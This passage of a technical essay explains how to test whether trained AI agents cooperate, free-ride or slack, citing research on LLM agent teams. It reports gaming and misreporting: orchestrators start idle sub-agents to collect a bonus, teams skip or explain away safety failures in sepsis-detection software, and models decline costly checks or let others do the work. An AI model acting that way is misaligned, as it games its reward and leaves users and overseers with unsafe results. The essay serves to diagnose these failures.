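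Very large amounts of data probably helped average out the noise. Each training step used 200 to 900 groups of 16 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that the signal was still highly variable and may not scale to hundreds of agents. They did not train a matching team with separate credit, so we can't tell whether such a team would have learned faster.

Training on common reward did not make the model cooperative in general. The researchers tested it in two games that were not part of the training. In a stag hunt for eight agents, six had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed, and any agent could take a smaller guaranteed payoff instead. Between training steps 50 and 200, the share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. In their written reasoning, the agents increasingly cited the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but they did not appeal explicitly to self-interest more often. In a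 public-goods game without punishment, contributions peaked at 81% of what agents had, fell to 31% and recovered to about half. With punishment, they stayed at 94–97%.

### Sub-agents started only to collect a bonus

More accurate credit for each agent can't help when the reward itself encourages the wrong behavior. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys teams in which one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task and starts sub-agents to work on the parts. The survey lists free-riding by sub-agents as a known failure under shared reward. It also describes orchestrators that start useless sub-agents to collect a bonus for working in parallel.

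Designers add a bonus for starting sub-agents because an untrained orchestrator may never try delegating. Suppose the orchestrator earns 1 for solving a task and an extra 0.02 for each sub-agent it starts. It can gain 0.4 by starting 20 sub-agents that do nothing, without getting any closer to a solution. Even if a perfect measure of each sub-agent's contribution showed that they were useless, the orchestrator would still have a reason to start them.

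The company Moonshot used a more careful version to train Kimi K2.5, a system with up to 100 sub-agents. According to Zhang's survey, its orchestrator received

task result + *λ*₁ × reward for parallel work + *λ*₂ × reward for sub-agents that finish.

The last term discourages sub-agents that never complete anything, although an orchestrator could still hand out trivial jobs. Moonshot therefore reduced both *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero during training, so only the task result counted in the end. It has not published the exact schedule. It also trained only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents fixed, partly because it was unclear how to divide the credit. *Avalon-M1* penalized teams for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed, but a team could similarly avoid the penalty by hiring specialists with nothing to do.

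An agent may also know exactly what its effort would achieve and still find that it doesn't pay. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave models a choice between a local reward of 0.35 and a check that would reveal a hidden danger to another agent. The check cost *k* and secured a team benefit worth 1, of which the checking agent received a share *α*. It gained by checking only if

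*α* > 0.35 + *k*.

When checking had a cost of 0.10, an agent with a 40% share lost by checking, although the team gained. As the share changed, three of the five models switched between checking and not checking close to the share at which an agent would break even. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked just below that share and always checked just above it. Claude Fable 5 checked in 98% of the cases where doing so reduced its own payoff. Nearly all the models' answers about the payoffs were correct, so those that declined to check were not confused about their contribution. A designer would have to raise their share or lower the cost to change their behaviour.

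### When no member has the job of checking

The teams in *Aligning AI Teams* neglected safety checks even though they weren't rewarded for it. In one task, a project manager and eight programmers built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but no solution could meet both requirements. The researchers compared each team with a single agent running on the same model.

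Teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five or less for two other models. Team members ran the finished program on real data less often, so they found fewer of its failures. When they did find one, they were less likely to try to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

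On average across the models, the share of cases caught rose 26 points when one programmer was made responsible for the whole system's safety and given authority to change anyone's code. Adding a written safety specification from the project manager raised the gain to 32 points and gave the most reliable results. A group chat helped some models, but not consistently. Neither telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety nor having agents review one another's work closed the gap.

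These results suggest that role assignment explains the change in behavior. The same models behaved differently once one of them had the job of checking the whole, although the researchers did not train the agents as a team or change their rewards or the rule for dividing credit. When no agent had that job, nobody's instructions covered the whole, and each programmer had reason to stay within its own part because models learn to follow their instructions closely. A team trained together might learn to check the whole if its reward included the safety result, but this experiment did not test that.

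The evidence that neglected checks caused the gap is weaker than the evidence that a safety lead helped. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams. That gap falls to 17 points after adjusting for whether anyone tested the program and found a failure, and to 4 after adjusting for whether anyone tried to fix it. However, another model judged these behaviours from the transcripts after being told how well the program had performed. Although it had to quote evidence, knowing the outcome could have biased its judgement of what counted as an attempted fix. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

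## Test whether trained agents depend on one another

An engineer who suspects that a trained agent is holding back can make it attack, or rerun the same hunt without it, and can repeat these tests thousands of times, which a biologist studying wolves cannot do. It makes sense to test incentives first, because if an agent would gain by dropping out, further training may lead it to do so, even if the group hunts well now.

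### Retrain one agent while the others stay fixed

In a unilateral-deviation test, the designer freezes the policies of all agents but one and lets that one go on learning from its own reward. The frozen agents are then just part of its environment, so, as *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) points out, any single-agent learning method will work. The number to record is

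gain from deviating = reward after retraining − reward before,

with the same frozen partners both times. If no agent can achieve a positive gain with any policy, the group is at a Nash equilibrium. Zhao and colleagues' switch to equal sharing could not settle this, because all their predators kept learning at once.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two hunters each have an expected payoff of 0.25, and an agent retrained beside a hunter with a fixed policy should learn to idle and raise its expected payoff to 0.5. Detecting that gain of 0.25 takes many hunts. The gain is about three times its standard error over 1,000 hunts with each policy, but smaller than its standard error over 100.

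A clear gain for the retrained agent shows that the group is not at an equilibrium. Finding no gain is weaker evidence that the group is at one, because the retrained agent may have missed a better policy. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) trained selfish "exploiters" against fixed partners in many games. In five scenarios of a game based on rock–paper–scissors, exploiters trained with one method did no better than an agent acting at random, but a second method produced strong exploiters against the same partners. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) therefore uses three methods with different starting points and keeps the best result. The designer should measure the winning policy again on new hunts, because the best of three noisy scores tends to be too high.

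The designer must check the retrained agent's reward as well as its behaviour. If the agent stops hunting and its reward falls, the cause is poor learning, not an incentive to do so.

A group can pass the test and still be bad at hunting. Two idlers in a stag hunt pass because neither gains by hunting alone. Agents that ignore one another can pass too. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) warns of another case, in which agents play set moves and unite against any agent that deviates from those moves. It helps to repeat the test with partners that always idle. An agent that keeps hunting beside hunters but stops beside idlers is probably in a stag hunt.

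### Remove or replace a partner

The designer can next remove one agent and measure how much worse the group does. Even a group of independent hunters does somewhat worse with one fewer member. In the earlier example of six wild dogs, removing one lowers the chance of a catch from 63.6% to 56.9%. A loss much larger than independent hunters would have suggests that the others relied on the missing agent. A smaller loss may mean that the agent did little, or that the others worked harder to make up for its absence, so the designer also needs their effort logs.

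It helps to measure the drop in performance from removing an agent twice, first with the remaining agents frozen and again after they have trained without it. A chaser that loses its blocker might fail at first because it keeps driving prey toward where the blocker used to be, then recover as it learns to hunt alone. The initial drop shows that the chaser's current policy depends on the blocker, while any drop that remains after retraining shows how much the task itself requires two agents.

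Replacing a trained partner with an idle one isolates the loss of the partner's effort, because the idle partner's body stays in the arena and still affects where the prey runs. A random partner can be a misleading lower limit. In one cooking scenario, Agapiou and colleagues found that a random agent scored higher than any trained one, because it stayed out of the way of skilled partners while the trained agents interfered with them.

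Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) found in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* that agents trained together can adopt brittle conventions that fail with partners that do not adapt. A team may also do worse with a new partner because that partner is a worse hunter. To tell these causes apart, the designer can train two teams independently and swap a member between them. If each original team succeeds in 80% of hunts and the mixed teams in only 45%, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, and the agents probably depend on habits they share with their old partners.

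A team can earn a high reward even when one agent contributes little. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of agents that cook soup in a simulated kitchen. It counted useful hand-offs, in which one agent's action made the other's possible, such as when one put an onion on the counter, the other picked it up, and the onion ended up where it was needed. In a kitchen where one cook could do everything, agents from two training methods earned the same reward of 120 when paired with copies of themselves, but one pair averaged 10.2 useful hand-offs and the other 1.8. With human partners, reward and hand-offs were closely correlated where the layout forced the pair to cooperate (0.81) but only weakly where it did not (0.19). A hunt needs a different measure, because this count would miss an agent that blocks the prey's escape but hands nothing over.

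### Melting Pot and its successor

Melting Pot applies partner replacement on a large scale. Researchers train a group of agents in a game, then test them among agents they have never met. The test shows whether the trained agents' cooperation survives a few outsiders when they are in the majority, and whether they can fit in with an established group when they are in the minority. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 test scenarios, and the second version has more than 250. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) adapts the approach to language-model agents.

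Three scenarios from the seven-player river-cleaning game show how much the partners matter:

- Four trained agents meet three newcomers that eat apples but never clean.
- Six trained agents meet one newcomer that cleans only when at least two others are cleaning.
- Three trained agents join four that spend much of their time cleaning, whatever the visitors do.

The score is the average reward of the trained agents. In the third scenario they get the most by never cleaning, so a high score there indicates successful free-riding. To see how this affects the other agents, the designer also has to record their reward, which Agapiou and colleagues suggest as a secondary measure.

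Rescaled scores can also be misleading. Melting Pot sets the worst agent's score at 0 and the best agent's at 1. In the Coins game, random agents did so badly that every trained group looked good, although none had learned to cooperate. As a hypothetical example, if random play earned −100 and the best agent earned 10, a group that earned 0 would still get a rescaled score of 0.91.

A contest based on Melting Pot had a similar weakness. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed entries tested on 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Higher-scoring entries tended to do better when a scenario did not require abilities such as reciprocity, and some lower-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocating. The winner used hand-written rules tailored to particular games. An average over all scenarios is therefore a poor measure of cooperation, although the estimates for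 some abilities are rough because few scenarios tested them.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extended two Melting Pot games by hiding some of the rules. In the cleaning game, agents had to discover which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste. Each language model first played in a team of five copies of itself, and then five different models played together. Every episode had five trials under the same hidden rules, and the agents kept notes between trials.

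In the mixed team, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team, but that total doesn't show how each model's reward changed. Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most from the change of partners.

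In the apple-harvesting game, Claude left apples to regrow when it played with copies of itself. When it played with the other models, it stopped doing so, and the orchard was bare about as soon as it was in those models' own teams. Restraint by one harvester mostly leaves apples for others to take, whereas one agent cleaning a river can keep it usable. These comparisons used only three sets of hidden rules and changed four partners at once. Replacing partners one at a time would help a designer identify which one caused a change.

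Guo and colleagues also measured how widely a team shared the cleaning. If agent *i* does a fraction *s*ᵢ of it, the effective number of cleaners is

1/(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*_N²).

The measure is 5 when five agents clean equally, and 2.5 when one does 60% of the cleaning and the other four do 10% each. It fell over the trials for nearly every model, which could mean either specialisation or free-riding. Total cleaning helps distinguish the two. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept both cleaning and rewards high with fewer cleaners, whereas four other models, including GPT-6-Sol, cleaned less in total and earned less.

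### Draw a Schelling diagram

Removing agents one at a time does not show which game the whole group is playing. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, does this by comparing two payoffs for every possible number of cooperating partners. In Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, *R*_c(*ℓ*) is the average payoff to cooperators when *ℓ* agents cooperate, and *R*_d(*ℓ*) is the average payoff to defectors. An agent with *ℓ* cooperating partners therefore chooses between

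*R*_c(*ℓ* + 1) if it cooperates and *R*_d(*ℓ*) if it defects.

The diagram plots both against *ℓ*, from 0 to *N* − 1. It extends to larger groups the check for fear and greed that Leibo and colleagues applied to pairs of wolves in Wolfpack. Its basic shapes match the four earlier games:

- If the cooperators' line is higher throughout, the game is by-product mutualism.
- If the defectors' line is higher throughout, but all would do better if all cooperated, it is a prisoner's dilemma.
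- If defectors do better with few cooperating partners and cooperators do better with many, it is a stag hunt.
- If cooperators do better with few cooperating partners and defectors do better with many, it is a snowdrift game.

Some hunts fit none of these, such as the earlier one in which a group of five shares prey worth 10, needs three hunters to succeed and has an effort cost of 0.5.

| Other agents hunting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
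|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for hunting | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Payoff for holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two lines cross twice, and the group can settle at three hunters or at none. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) defines the minimum viable coalition size as the smallest number of cooperators at which each of them is better off than if everyone defected. Here that number is three. Larger coalitions are generally harder to assemble.

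To test trained agents, the designer first needs one policy that cooperates and one that defects. Hughes and colleagues obtained these policies by changing the environment. In their river-cleaning game, they made some agents unable to clean and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage cleaning. In their harvesting game, they stopped some agents from picking apples where few were left. The diagrams for both games confirmed a conflict between individual and group interests. With five interchangeable agents, six group compositions are enough to draw a diagram's two lines.

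The diagram's accuracy depends on the quality of these policies. If the cooperators hunt poorly, their line will be too low, and a mutually beneficial hunt may look like a dilemma. The diagram also compares only two behaviors, so it can miss cases where an agent gains by putting less effort into the hunt. Retraining can find such behavior, but only with the partners whose policies the designer has frozen.

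Averages can mislead when agents have different roles. Suppose a chaser gains 2 by cooperating and a blocker loses 1. The average gain is 0.5, so cooperation looks worthwhile for everyone, but the blocker will stop cooperating. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) avoids this problem by drawing a separate pair of lines for each agent. The number of prey also matters. In a simulated stag hunt in *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024), joining more than two other hunters risked failure when there was one stag, but with two stags, hunters' payoffs kept rising as more joined.

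### Change the cost of effort and the size of the group

The designer can find out how close the group is to collapse by raising the effort cost in small steps, letting the agents train at each step, and then lowering it again. A diagram drawn at a single effort cost does not show this.

In the earlier example, two agents share prey worth 10. If solo success is 10% and joint success is 60%, joining a hunter adds 0.5 × 10/2 = 2.5 to an agent's expected reward, but hunting beside an idler adds only 0.5. The pair should keep hunting until the penalty for hunting reaches about 2.5. Once both have stopped, neither has a reason to start again until the penalty falls below 0.5. This gap between the stopping and restarting points is typical of a stag hunt. If the success rates are instead 30% and 60%, hunting adds 1.5 in either case, so the agents should stop and restart at about the same penalty.

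Agents may also fail to resume hunting because they have almost stopped exploring. To check this, the designer can train a new agent at the lower cost beside an idle agent whose policy is frozen. The new agent will learn to idle too in a stag hunt, but will learn to hunt in by-product mutualism.

Moving frozen policies into a larger group tests only whether the learned behavior still works there. Training the agents further in that group tests whether their incentives have changed. When agents share the prey but bear their own hunting costs, we should expect more free-riding in larger groups. If effort also falls under a common reward, even though an extra hunter would still add as much as before, noisy credit assignment is a more likely cause. We can measure how much an extra hunter adds by using the effort curves described earlier together with groups programmed always to hunt.

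Willis and colleagues tested strategies written by language models in groups of 4 to 256, mixing collective and selfish strategies in different proportions and drawing 200 random groups for each mixture. They recorded the group's total reward, which shows how much selfish strategies harm the group. Recording each type's average reward in the same runs would also show which type gains by switching to the other.

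### Moving together is not proof of coordination

If two hunters follow the same prey, their movements will be correlated even if neither can see the other, because both turn when the prey turns. Statistical measures of influence are designed to correct for such common causes, but they don't always succeed.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, tested trained teams in 37 scenarios. They found that in 24 scenarios, two agents' simultaneous actions were related beyond what their current observations explained. In 30 scenarios, one agent's past helped to predict the other's next action beyond what the other's own past predicted.

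Independent hunters could pass both tests. If two hunters lose sight of the prey and each remembers which way it was running, they will turn the same way, and their current observations will not explain why. If one hunter sees the prey turn a step before the other does, its past will predict the other's next move. Tessera and colleagues compared each result with data in which they had shuffled every agent's actions within an episode, but shuffling also breaks the link between each hunter and the prey. They counted any value above the shuffled average as a pass, and a value can exceed that average by chance alone. They acknowledge that their measures show statistical dependence, not causation.

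To test causally whether an agent responds to its partner, the designer can pause a hunt, show the agent a false position for its partner without changing the prey's position, and check whether the agent's action probabilities change. If they do, the designer can run whole hunts with false positions to see whether responding to the partner was helping the agents catch prey. The false positions should be plausible ones taken from other hunts, because a network may behave erratically when the partner vanishes or appears inside a wall.

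### From results to a diagnosis

The table lists the expected result for each kind of group. In the last two rows, the agent under test idles while others work.

| Diagnosis | Retrain one agent | Remove or replace a partner | Schelling diagram | Change the effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent action | Depends on the payoffs | Loss matches the independence baseline; the others move as before | Any shape | Depends on the payoffs |
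| By-product mutualism with coordination | It hunts whether its partners hunt or idle | Loss exceeds the baseline; the others change what they do | Cooperators higher throughout | Hunting stops and restarts at about the same cost |
| Fragile stag hunt | It hunts beside hunters and idles beside idlers | With an idle partner, the others stop hunting after more training | Defectors higher on the left, cooperators on the right | Hunting restarts only at a much lower cost |
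| Free-riding | It stays idle and would lose reward by working | Removing it costs the group little | Defectors higher at the current number of hunters | It starts working if effort becomes cheap enough |
| Lazy agent | It starts working, and the common reward rises | Removing it costs the group little | Cooperators higher at the current number of hunters | It may stay idle even if effort is free |

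Free-riders and lazy agents look the same when the designer removes them, so the designer should use retraining to tell them apart. Retraining should start from a policy that can already hunt, or a lazy agent may learn to idle again and look like a free-rider. One group can also match several rows. For example, two agents may coordinate while a third shares their catch without helping, so the designer should repeat the tests for each agent.
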